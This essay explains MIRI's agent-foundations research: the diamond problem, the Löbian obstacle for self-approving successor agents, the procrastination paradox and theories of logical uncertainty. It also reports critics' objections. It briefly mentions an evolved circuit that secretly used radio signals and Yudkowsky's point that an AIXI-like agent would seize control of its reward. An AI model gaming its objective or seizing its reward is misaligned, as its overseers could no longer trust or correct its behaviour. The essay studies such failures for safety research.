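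A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons. In June, Soares (2015) said in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* that he wanted the machine to work this out too, and perhaps to ask its user whether different isotopes of carbon count. He did not want it to decide that none of these nuclei was "true carbon" and ransack the universe looking for some. People seem to handle such changes by starting with mid-sized things, such as rocks and other people, and adding smaller parts as they learn about them, but nobody had turned this reasoning into an algorithm.

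Soares posted *MIRI's Approach* on the web forum LessWrong under the username So8res (2015), and two commenters questioned whether the diamond problem was a useful simplification. Jacob Cannell suspected that it was as hard as building a safe AI. He argued that "diamond" is a pattern in a person's picture of the world, so a programmer would have to copy much of that picture into the machine, and by then might as well give it a better goal.

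The agenda gives Cannell's objection some support. Among the problems of giving a machine good goals, Soares and Fallenstein listed building world-models with several layers, so that the machine could locate the things its goals refer to. The diamond example therefore removes the question of what people value but keeps the question of how to connect a goal to anything in the world. A solution would help with both diamonds and human welfare, but it would not settle what the goal should refer to, which is much harder to specify for human welfare than for diamond, where four covalent bonds per carbon atom are enough.

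Kaj Sotala objected to assuming unlimited computing power. Soares had said that extra computing power could not make a problem harder, since it can be left unused. Sotala replied that the assumption might still lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single, maximally detailed model of the world, so a change of physics seems very disruptive. A real machine would keep several models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only when the precision was worth the extra computation. The challenge would then be to keep its goals attached to the same concept whichever model it was using. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this anyway, because any general AI would need it, in which case the problem would not meet MIRI's own requirement that it be uncrowded.

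He is more convincing about the models than about the goals. A machine has to know how atoms relate to protons to predict well, but Yudkowsky had pointed out to Steinhardt in 2013 that a faulty goal does not make its predictions worse.

### What computer chess can and cannot show

To explain why theory should come first, Soares and Fallenstein compared AI with chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that someone was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued this partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculating machine follows from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

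In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. It would build a tree of every possible continuation, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that draws and another that wins. After the second, every reply leads to a draw. Black would choose the win after the first move, so White should play the second. The right move does follow from the position, though not in one step as Poe had imagined.

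The full tree of chess moves is far too large for any computer to search, and Deep Blue came 46 years after Shannon's paper. Practical programs look some way ahead and then estimate the value of the position they reach. Shannon's tree defines the value they are estimating, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for agents in general. They thought confidence in an AI required knowing exactly what problem it was supposed to solve and why that particular AI would solve it. The second question had to wait for a real design, but researchers could already study the first.

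Chess supports part of this, because it shows that people can work out a theory decades before they have a machine good enough to use it, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church also did for computation. But chess has exact rules and an agreed definition of winning, and programmers can test a chess program in as many games as they like without hurting anyone. Shannon's theory helped them build a strong player, and safety was not an issue.

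Soares preferred the comparison with probability theory, which Andrey Kolmogorov gave a rigorous mathematical foundation in the twentieth century after centuries of paradoxes. But insurers were pricing life policies long before Kolmogorov, so in this example theory improved a practice that already worked tolerably well. Soares thought researchers could have made considerable progress on neural networks without formally understanding probability, though he expected them to have more trouble making reliable ones.

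The main argument for doing theory first was that testing might not reveal a serious mistake in time. Soares cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary program design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. The winning circuit instead used the tracks on its board as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Testing on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation left out radio waves. A test in a room without computers would have caught it, though, and the mistake did no harm. With a superintelligent system, Soares and Fallenstein feared that the first failure that revealed a mistake might also be a catastrophe.

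Cannell thought MIRI was making things unnecessarily difficult. He argued that developers could test safety while their AIs were still about as capable as children, and keep the safest designs as they scaled up. Soares agreed with another commenter that this works only if people can say which safety properties will survive when a system gets more resources. This was the same disagreement Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had over whether good behaviour in one setting is evidence of how a system will behave in another.

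Soares and Fallenstein weakened their claim that theory must come first as they revised the agenda. In an earlier version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they wrote that where mistakes can cost lives it is crucial "that the theory come first". In the later version, only "certain theoretical insights" had to come first, which is easier to defend but leaves open which insights those are.

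Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its picture of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain a method that people could follow, but he mentioned another possible answer, that the programmer doesn't know because "it's just a big neural net" trained for a long time. The second answer is much closer to how today's strongest systems came about. Engineers understand the training procedure well, but nobody wrote down how the finished network should represent carbon. Very capable AI could therefore be built without this kind of theory. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for that, writing that poorly understood methods might be enough to reach superintelligence, but that people would be unlikely to be able to align the result. The success of neural networks therefore doesn't show whether Soares and Fallenstein were right about safety.

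### Is this just general AI theory?

Soares and Fallenstein raised the objection to their own agenda that decision theory and uncertainty about mathematics sound like general theoretical AI research, and that someone choosing problems by intuition would put more weight on constraining an AI or teaching it values. The objection matters because one of their four tests for a problem was whether it focused on alignment.

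MIRI's researchers admitted that progress on their topics might make it easier to build intelligent systems in general, but argued that it would help far more with building aligned ones. Developers can make a system more capable by trial and error, without knowing why a method works. But to judge whether the system is safe, they need to know what its shortcuts are meant to approximate, and without a theory they would have to rely on intuition.

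The strength of this reply depends on how much each side gains, which Soares and Fallenstein did not try to measure. There was already some evidence that such theory attracts people who want to build powerful AI. Soares noted that the founders of Google DeepMind had named the completion of Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, which drew on Hutter's work, as one of four signs that it was time to start on general AI. He meant this as evidence that theory is useful, but it also suggests that a theory of ideal agents can speed up the work MIRI worried about.

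When a questioner raised this concern in June 2015, Soares agreed that a good theory of uncertainty about mathematics would quite likely make advanced AI arrive sooner. He would still rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years consisting of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". The comparison is persuasive if the theory is finished in time and developers use it. If only the capability gains are ready in time, advanced AI arrives sooner and is still built on hacks. Soares listed unfinished theory as one of the ways MIRI's work could turn out not to matter. Another was that people might be able to build a safe AI without understanding it, though he didn't think this likely enough "to bet the universe on it".

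His hope for the next five years was what he called a "fully naturalized AIXI", a theoretical account of how to build a safe AI by brute force, given unlimited computing power. He called that timescale wildly optimistic and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any one of the agenda's topics. The five big problems he had in mind were:

- reasoning well about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out;
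- finding the best available decision, given a model of the world and a utility function;
- learning about the world from inside it;
- finding what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner.

All five problems come from highly reliable agent design, and none is about what an AI should value or how to get it to accept correction. At another question session in October 2016, Soares said that logical induction, his colleague Scott Garrabrant's new result on uncertainty about mathematics, was serious progress on two of the five, and maybe three (MIRI, 2016).

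## What is the Löbian obstacle, and can an AI trust a successor like itself?

MIRI had been working on one of the five problems on Soares's list, how to reason about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner, since the workshop of November 2012. An AI that rewrites its own code, or builds a better AI to take over its work, has to judge whether the new system will pursue the same goal. In June 2013 Yudkowsky posted a draft paper on this question, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, written with Marcello Herreshoff. A tiling agent approves building agents very like itself, with similar goals, which approve others in turn, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

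Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started with the simplest design, an agent that acts only on formal proofs, and found that it could not approve even an exact copy of itself. They named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle because it follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent has a goal and a proof system, which logicians call a theory and often label T. Suppose the agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the town downstream never floods. T contains ordinary arithmetic and a description of the dam and the river. The agent takes an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it will either keep the town dry or change nothing.

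*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a similar agent with two parts. A clever component, the suggester, proposes an action along with a proof that it does at least as well as some fallback, such as doing nothing. A simple component, the verifier, checks the proof, and the agent uses the fallback if the check fails. The agent doesn't have to trust the suggester, because the verifier rejects any invalid proof.

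Now suppose the dam controller could build a faster controller to replace it. The new controller would have the same goal and would also act only on proofs in T. To approve the replacement, the old controller has to prove that building it is safe, which depends on what the new controller will do.

The old controller cannot simply work out in advance what its successor will do. The reference page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers could have played chess as well as the machine did if they could have predicted its every move. They had to rely on knowing how it searched for moves. Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. Fallenstein and Soares covered the topic in a technical report for MIRI in January 2015.

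The dam controller therefore cannot list the gates its successor will open during next spring's floods and check each one. It has to prove something general, such as "every action my successor takes will be safe", while knowing only how the successor chooses. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a rule for their agents and called it the Vingean principle.

Even if an agent never changes its code, it needs this kind of proof that its successor will act well. Fallenstein and Soares treated leaving the code alone as a choice like any other, since the agent running the same code tomorrow is also a successor.

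### Löb's theorem

The general proof requires the claim that whatever T proves is true. People who use T generally believe this, but T itself cannot prove it. So although the parent accepts proofs in T and the successor acts only on such proofs, the parent cannot conclude that it should accept whatever the successor does.

By Löb's theorem, for any statement φ, T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ. T gives no advance assurance that a proof of a φ nobody has proved would be trustworthy.

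The proof uses a trick that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, which lets a statement of arithmetic refer to itself. Let L be the statement "if L is provable, then φ", where "provable" means provable in T. The argument then runs as follows, and T can carry out every step:

1. Suppose L is provable. Since L is the same as "if L is provable, then φ", that conditional is provable.
2. If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable too, because T is strong enough to check the proof.
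3. Combining these two provable statements gives a proof of φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable.
4. Now assume that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Together with the last step, this gives "if L is provable, then φ".
5. But that is exactly L, so T has proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and "if L is provable, then φ" yields φ.

The argument holds for any sentence φ. If φ is "0 = 1", then "if φ is provable, then φ" means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies that T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

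### How the obstacle arises

The dam controller runs into the theorem when it tries to approve its successor:

1. The controller may build the successor only if T proves that every action the successor takes will be safe.
2. By inspecting the successor's code, the controller can prove in T that the successor will open a gate only if it has found a proof in T that opening the gate is safe.
3. To get from "T proves that opening this gate is safe" to "opening this gate is safe", the controller needs T to prove "if T proves that opening this gate is safe, then it is safe". Since it cannot predict which gates the successor will open, it needs this for every gate and every other action.
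4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that conditional for an action, T also proves that the action is safe.
5. T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates at once during a flood.

If T lacks the conditionals, the controller cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. If someone adds them to T as axioms, the controller can approve the successor, but it can also approve anything else, so requiring proofs no longer protects the town. In the version with a suggester and a verifier, T would then prove that every action does at least as well as the fallback, which, as Fallenstein and Soares pointed out, would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

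Fallenstein and Soares also noted a consequence for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that the Singularity Institute had offered as a toy model in 2010. If their agent's fallback is to keep choosing later actions by proof, the agent is almost the same as a Gödel machine, and it is very hard for the suggester to find the proof it needs.

The controller can trust a proof only after it has seen it and can check each line, but a successor is useful largely because it will find proofs the controller has not yet seen. Limits on computing power do not remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with finite memory and time.

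### An agent that puts things off forever

Trusting a successor too much also causes a failure. Fallenstein and Soares described an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, at any time. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it does not press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox in 2013.

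If T contains the forbidden conditionals, the agent can turn this reasoning into a formal proof. If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot show that its next self's proof would be trustworthy. It therefore cannot justify waiting, and falls back on pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle stops an agent from making a good change to itself, but it also stops the agent from trusting its later self to do a job that never gets done. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

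### Tempting repairs

Several repairs look reasonable but fail. One relaxes the rule for acting so that an action is acceptable if T proves either that it is safe or that it is acceptable. An action's acceptability then follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem T proves every statement of that kind. The agent can therefore accept any action without considering whether it is safe.

Another repair is to give each generation a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares took ZFC as T₀. T₁ is ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. No theory in the series proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. An agent that uses T₇ can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify a successor of its own in this way.

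Under this arrangement, the agent with the button could put off pressing it at most seven times. But an agent meant to improve itself a million times would need to start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. Starting above every finite number does not avoid the countdown, because the first successor has to take a finite number.

The limit may matter less than it seems, because a large enough starting number would cover any realistic amount of rewriting. The other drawback is that each generation can prove less than its parent. For example, in one mathematical game a player cuts the heads off a hydra, which grows new heads after every cut, yet every strategy eventually wins. Ordinary arithmetic proves this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights together. Arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever arithmetic proves is true does prove it for all heights. An agent that moved from this stronger system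 down to ordinary arithmetic would therefore lose mathematics it could use before, even though it made the change to become more capable.

### Counting up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an endless sequence of theories in which T₁ has axioms stating that whatever T₂ proves is true, T₂ has the same axioms about T₃, and so on. The obvious version is inconsistent. Raising every theory's subscript by one turns a proof in T₁ into a proof in T₂, and T₁ is strong enough to show this. So T₁ proves that T₂ proves whatever T₁ does, and therefore that whatever T₁ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this about itself is inconsistent.

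To block the shift, they attached a condition to each axiom. Each theory in the series was built on arithmetic, and its axioms supported trust in the next theory only if the current theory's number was not the code for a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. As far as anyone knows, set theory has no contradictions, so every number meets the condition. Arithmetic can prove this for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. Raising every number therefore no longer works.

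Agents with these theories can build successors forever, and none falls below a fixed minimum strength. But the theories also prove that some number fails the condition, which means they prove that set theory is inconsistent, so the agents believe something that is almost certainly false.

Fallenstein found a better series in 2013, in which every theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true things. Each theory also proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only for statements about every moment in time that a single counterexample would refute. "The town does not flood on any day" is such a statement, because one flood would refute it. The procrastinating agent relies on a different kind of statement, such as "Somebody will press the button one day", which no finite number of days without a press would refute.

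Fallenstein and Soares showed how to fit expected utility into this framework. Their agent adds up the points it expects at each future step, giving later points less and less weight so that the total is finite. It can then calculate a limit on how much the distant future could add, and state "this plan is at least as good as the fallback" in the required form. The agent can justify any number of rewrites of itself without losing logical strength. The method still assumes that the agent can describe its surroundings in formal logic, though it may assign probabilities to several such descriptions. It also assumes that a computer could in principle calculate how those surroundings develop.

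### A number the agent does not know

Another method in the 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for all generations. The theory has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number whose value no axiom fixes. Its new axioms have the form "if κ is greater than zero and this theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ".

Suppose the dam controller's criterion is that the town stays dry for κ steps. If the successor proves that an action keeps the town dry for κ steps, the parent can conclude only that it does so for κ − 1 steps. Because this conclusion is slightly weaker than what the successor proved, the theory avoids asserting outright that whatever it proves is true. The theory is consistent because its axioms hold whatever number κ stands for. The new axioms apply only when κ is positive, so they are trivially true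 when κ is 0, and if they hold for one value, they hold for the next.

An outside observer can see that κ could be a billion or more, so an action the agent approves is safe for any length of time we choose, but the agent cannot conclude this itself. It is also unclear what κ would mean to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe a theory that mentions κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the method as a technical demonstration, not as a way for a real AI to think.

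Fallenstein and Soares later worked on a related idea, model polymorphism, in which mathematical models of an unspecified size replace κ. In 2015 Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented part of it in HOL4, a program that checks every step of proofs written in higher-order logic. They built a model of this logic inside the logic itself, and so obtained a computer-checked form of "if φ is provable, then φ". To do this they had to assume the existence of an infinite set so large that the logic cannot prove it exists, and model polymorphism required an endless series of such assumptions. The work showed that researchers could carry out the reasoning in real software, but not that a machine could use it to control a physical system such as a dam.

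### Does the problem disappear with probabilities?

Real agents rarely prove anything about the world, so one could object that the Löbian obstacle affects only agents that insist on proof. For the reasons he gave the sceptics in 2013, Yudkowsky wanted something like proof only for an AI's changes to its own code, not for its reasoning about the world.

At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász had already designed a system that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities. If the system gives a statement a probability between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that its probability for that statement lies between a and b. It can therefore estimate its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly.

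That small inexactness keeps the system from contradicting itself. Let G be the statement "the system gives G a probability below one half". If the system gave G a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this probability was below one half, and so certain of G, which would require a probability of 1. If it gave G 0.7, it would be certain that G was false, which would require a probability of 0. The only consistent value is exactly one half. The system is then certain that its probability for G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but uncertain which side of one half it is on.

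Christiano and his colleagues had therefore found a reasoner that could talk about its own beliefs more freely than a proof system can without becoming inconsistent. It was not yet an agent, because no computer can run it and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not know how to build a decision procedure on it. In 2014 Fallenstein showed that it was also open to the procrastination paradox, in nearly the same form as systems that use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares took this as evidence that some difficulty of this sort would remain whatever kind of reasoning future AIs use. Their informal version of the paradox needs only an agent that trusts its later self enough.

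Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoners. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit him with the observation but add that he did not use it to show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw a further difficulty that arises only with probabilities. Logical proof is monotonic, meaning a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so a simple verifier can safely accept proofs from a suggester it does not trust. But new evidence can raise or lower a probability. Suppose an untrusted suggester shows the dam controller ten true reports of dams that survived a certain manoeuvre and leaves out fifty reports of dams that burst. Every report will pass a check, and the conclusion will still be badly wrong. In his announcement,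 Yudkowsky called finding a probabilistic version an even deeper problem than the one the paper had partly solved.

They also left open a problem caused by limited computing power. An agent that cannot examine every option cannot insist on the best one, but if it accepts any successor that is good enough, it will accept one that barely meets the standard as readily as an excellent one. They thought Schmidhuber's rule of switching only to something provably better was too vague to solve this problem.

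### Steinhardt's objection and Fallenstein's reply

Jacob Steinhardt, who had debated the strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, pressed the objection further in an online exchange with Fallenstein. He argued that people reason fairly reliably about how they and others will behave without hitting a Löbian obstacle, and he saw no reason to expect AI to be fundamentally different.

Steinhardt also proposed a concrete method for stable self-modification, in which an AI could replace the part of its program that chooses actions, but only with versions it could easily analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and work out which groups could lead to which. Checking that a new version never reaches a bad group is then a routine calculation, and engineers already verify quite complex software this way. The method rules out many changes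 that are safe but hard to analyse, though he did not think this a serious loss.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began from the same idea, that a change should come with a proof of its safety. But Steinhardt was thinking of an engineer who examines a program in detail. Suppose an AI builds a successor, which builds another, and so on for a million generations. Nobody can examine the millionth design in advance, because a much smarter machine will have invented it. The only available argument is that each generation builds only safe successors, so the millionth will be safe. The first AI must also be able to use this argument, but Löb's theorem prevents it.

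The two sides were therefore partly discussing different tasks. A commenter in the same exchange described an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm in a box, next to a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with a noticeable chance of pressing the button. Suppose the AI proposes to replace one sorting method in its code with a faster one. Since both methods put every list in the same order, the change doesn't affect anything the module protects, and the module could verify this without verifying its own soundness. The difficulty arises when the AI proposes a new planner that will choose different actions, or a new safety module that will judge them. Steinhardt's method would cover some of those cases and forbid the rest.

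Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself without altering its values. If the emulation relied on careful but imperfect human judgement, Fallenstein expected that its values would drift or that it would stop well before a billion changes. Fallenstein thought human reasoning avoids Löb's theorem but is not reliable enough for this task. Steinhardt agreed that this was roughly where they differed. He thought it likely that some more human-like form of reasoning would avoid the theorem and still be safe enough.

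Steinhardt's larger complaint was that MIRI had not tested the argument against concrete examples. He said all the examples he could think of, from his own work in AI and from colleagues who verify programs, suggested the opposite conclusion. Fallenstein answered that some toy models ran into the obstacle, but that there was no real self-improving AI to use as an example because nobody could yet write one down.

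Fallenstein's reply is persuasive about what an AI would need if it had to be almost certain of each of a billion changes, but it does not establish that such an AI will exist. Today's self-rewriting coding agents choose changes by their test scores, so the Löbian obstacle does not limit them, but they also lack the kind of guarantee Fallenstein wanted.

### How much did the obstacle matter?

Another commenter doubted that any single mathematical model of self-improvement was likely to be relevant. The commenter argued that one could equally well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. If there were ten billion similarly plausible models, research on one of them would almost certainly be wasted. The commenter thought MIRI would do more good by training people to reason well and encouraging capable people to care about the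 whole world's welfare.

Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper on how an economy could build another economy while keeping the prices of whatever people value for its own sake, since this would be a different angle on preserving goals through change. He saw a first formal model as a way to make faults easy to state. Hutter's AIXI, for example, had helped him say exactly what was wrong with a certain picture of an agent, including that such an agent would seize control of its reward. He hoped that somebody would list five important properties that tiling agents lacked, and said that this alone would make the tiling agents paper worth writing.

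He also wrote, much as he told Steinhardt that October, that whoever built a Friendly AI might resolve the Löbian obstacle while doing something else. Failing to overcome it would therefore not show that safe self-improvement was impossible.

### An announced solution and a new approach

In a 2018 MIRI update, Nate Soares wrote that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem while working on other things. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not spending much time writing papers. The paper does not seem to have appeared. Demski and his colleagues, who would have had good reason to cite it, list no tiling paper by Soares in their 2025 references. Outsiders therefore cannot check which assumptions his solution makes, or whether it avoids the procrastination paradox.

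Other researchers kept working on probabilistic approaches. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collection includes two posts by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. One is a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling, and the other explains why tiling is hard for agents that use logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

In 2024, Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, called for collaborators on tiling in *Seeking Collaborators*. A commenter thought the Löbian obstacle mattered for an AI that improves itself without limit all the way to superintelligence. For less ambitious systems, the commenter preferred to keep the learning method fixed and let only what the AI learns become very powerful. Such an AI would not have to approve a replacement for its learning method, which may make it easier to prove useful things about the AI.

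Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether an agent could approve a successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport ask a slightly different question, whether an agent would want to alter its later self if it could. If it would not, they say that it trusts its later self. They hope eventually to use the same mathematics to study when people can justifiably trust an AI, and when an AI would be content to let people change it.

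Demski and his colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, which means that an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. A world where an agent did worse because of the brand of chip it ran on would be unfair.

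In a fair world, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can do just as well by behaving as the modified version would. A robot that could solder in a circuit to make itself turn left tomorrow could instead pretend to solder and then turn left anyway. Demski and his colleagues found this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled every choice in advance does not have to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

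An agent that makes one choice at a time has to trust its future self. It can also have good reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks such an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. Two green presses earn the agent $10, two red presses earn it $5, and one of each earns nothing. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $3.50 from red and $3 from green, so it chooses red. Pressing green twice would earn more, so the agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies.

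Demski and his colleagues first ruled out these traps by assumption, but that came close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. In their main theorem, the agent instead knows that its later self will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, without knowing which action that will be. This satisfies the Vingean principle. The theorem shows that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

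Two of the assumptions are especially strong. The first is that each modification changes only one of the agent's choices and cannot lead to further modifications, which rules out the long chains of rewriting that had worried MIRI. The second is that the agent values its later self's best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and his colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the results mathematical sketches and acknowledge that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own probabilities. The system from MIRI's first workshop would allow this without contradiction, but no computer could run it. Demski and his colleagues think logical induction, which can also handle such reasoning, is a better starting point, but they do not yet have a tiling theorem based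 on it.

The later paper *Tiling Without Omniscience* allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later self's best choice. If the agent underestimates that value by at most some amount, such as 0.1 points of expected utility, it will prefer a modification to leaving itself alone by at most the same amount. That preference disappears only if the errors shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every available self-modification at once. The theorem does not guarantee that any agent will learn this well.

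## Why did MIRI want a theory of uncertainty about mathematics?

An agent may have every line of its successor's code and still not know what the successor will do. The code settles the answer, but working it out would take too long. MIRI's researchers called this logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the problem in their 2014 agenda with a box. A ball goes in through one chute, passes through a complicated machine and comes out of one of two other chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can be unsure where the ball will come out, and probability theory handles this well. But someone with complete blueprints could be just as unsure, because the machine has too many parts to follow. Standard probability theory can't represent that second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes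 that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of π to show where this assumption comes from. By the rules of probability, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. You must therefore be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if you have never calculated it. If the digit is not a 7, the same rules require you to be certain that it isn't.

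A sensible person who had not calculated a particular digit of π would give each possible value a probability of 10%. The statistician I. J. Good recognised as early as 1950 that this conflicts with the rules of probability. The conflict also affects the best-known argument for those rules, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always win money from someone who gives it 10%, so by that standard it is irrational not to know all the digits of π.

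### Why an agent would need such a theory

Soares and Fallenstein expected almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning to involve logical uncertainty. The dam controller, for example, may have exact equations for the river but no time to run them for every setting of the gates, so it has to estimate what they imply. It has the same difficulty predicting what software will do, including a successor that will run the dam next year.

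The controller faces the same problem with its own code. To choose between two actions, it has to consider what would follow if its program produced one output or the other, which partly depends on a calculation it has not finished. And because it is a small part of the world it is trying to predict, it can never calculate everything its beliefs imply.

MIRI wanted to know what an estimate should approximate when the calculation behind it cannot be completed. Shannon had answered this question for chess by describing a search of the full game tree. Weather forecasters and chess programs can make such estimates without a theory, but for logical uncertainty there was no agreement on the ideal to approximate, or even on the criteria for one.

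### Lotteries over complete theories

The standard approach dates from a 1964 paper by the logician Haim Gaifman. It uses complete theories, which are lists that mark every statement of arithmetic as true or false without contradiction. There are many such lists, because the usual axioms leave some statements undecided. In a lottery over the lists, the probability of a statement is the chance of drawing a list that marks it true. Probabilities assigned this way are coherent, and every theorem gets probability 1 because it is true on every list.

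No computer can calculate such probabilities exactly. If one could, it could go through the statements in order, accept each one or its negation, whichever was more probable given its earlier choices, and so produce a complete, consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's work rules out. A program can only keep improving its estimates so that they approach a coherent probability distribution in the limit.

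In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which a program can approximate. The method draws statements at random, favouring short ones, and adds each to a growing theory unless it contradicts what is already there. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version by Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant that draws computer programs instead, each of which can print many statements.

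Hutter and three colleagues defined a different lottery in 2013. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Under their lottery, someone who checks more and more even numbers should approach certainty that the conjecture is true. At MIRI's workshop that July, Will Sawin of Princeton and Demski, then at the University of Southern California, showed that a program that combines this attractive property with some other plausible ones must go badly wrong elsewhere. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

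Suppose a program revises its probabilities every day and approaches certainty about every true generalisation of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture. Gödel's trick lets us write a statement S that means "after any given day, there will be a later day when the program gives S a probability below 1%".

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, say day 5,000, the program always gives S at least 1%.
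2. "From day 5,000 on, S always gets at least 1%" is then a true generalisation that the program can check day by day, so it approaches certainty about it.
3. That generalisation contradicts S, so the program's probability for S must fall towards zero, and so below 1%. This contradicts step 1.
4. S is therefore true, yet the program keeps giving it less than 1%.

The same argument works with one in a million instead of 1%. So a program that learns confidently from examples will assign low probabilities to some short, true statements of a more complicated kind. No computer can approximate Hutter and his colleagues' lottery, and MIRI's researchers had to decide which good properties to give up.

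### Good beliefs before the proof arrives

Approaching coherence in the limit is also a weak requirement. In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares pointed out that a program can satisfy it while giving a theorem any probability until it finds a proof. The dam controller could meet this requirement and still have sensible beliefs about a simulation only after running it.

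MIRI wanted a program to notice relationships between statements early. If exactly one of three statements is true, their probabilities should come to add up to about 1 well before anyone knows which it is. MIRI also wanted the program to learn frequencies, so that after seeing that about a tenth of the earlier digits of π are 7s, it gives a distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7. MIRI reported in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* that it could get either property, but that it was "difficult to get both at once".

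*Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* shows why a lottery over programs has difficulty learning frequencies. Suppose 90% of a long series of facts are true, and the lottery drops any program that makes a wrong prediction. One program guesses "true" at random 90% of the time, the correct frequency. Each guess is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its chance of surviving 100 facts is about one in 400 million. A program that guesses only on every tenth fact has a 14% chance. The lottery therefore comes to favour programs that make almost no predictions, so it gives little guidance about the next fact.

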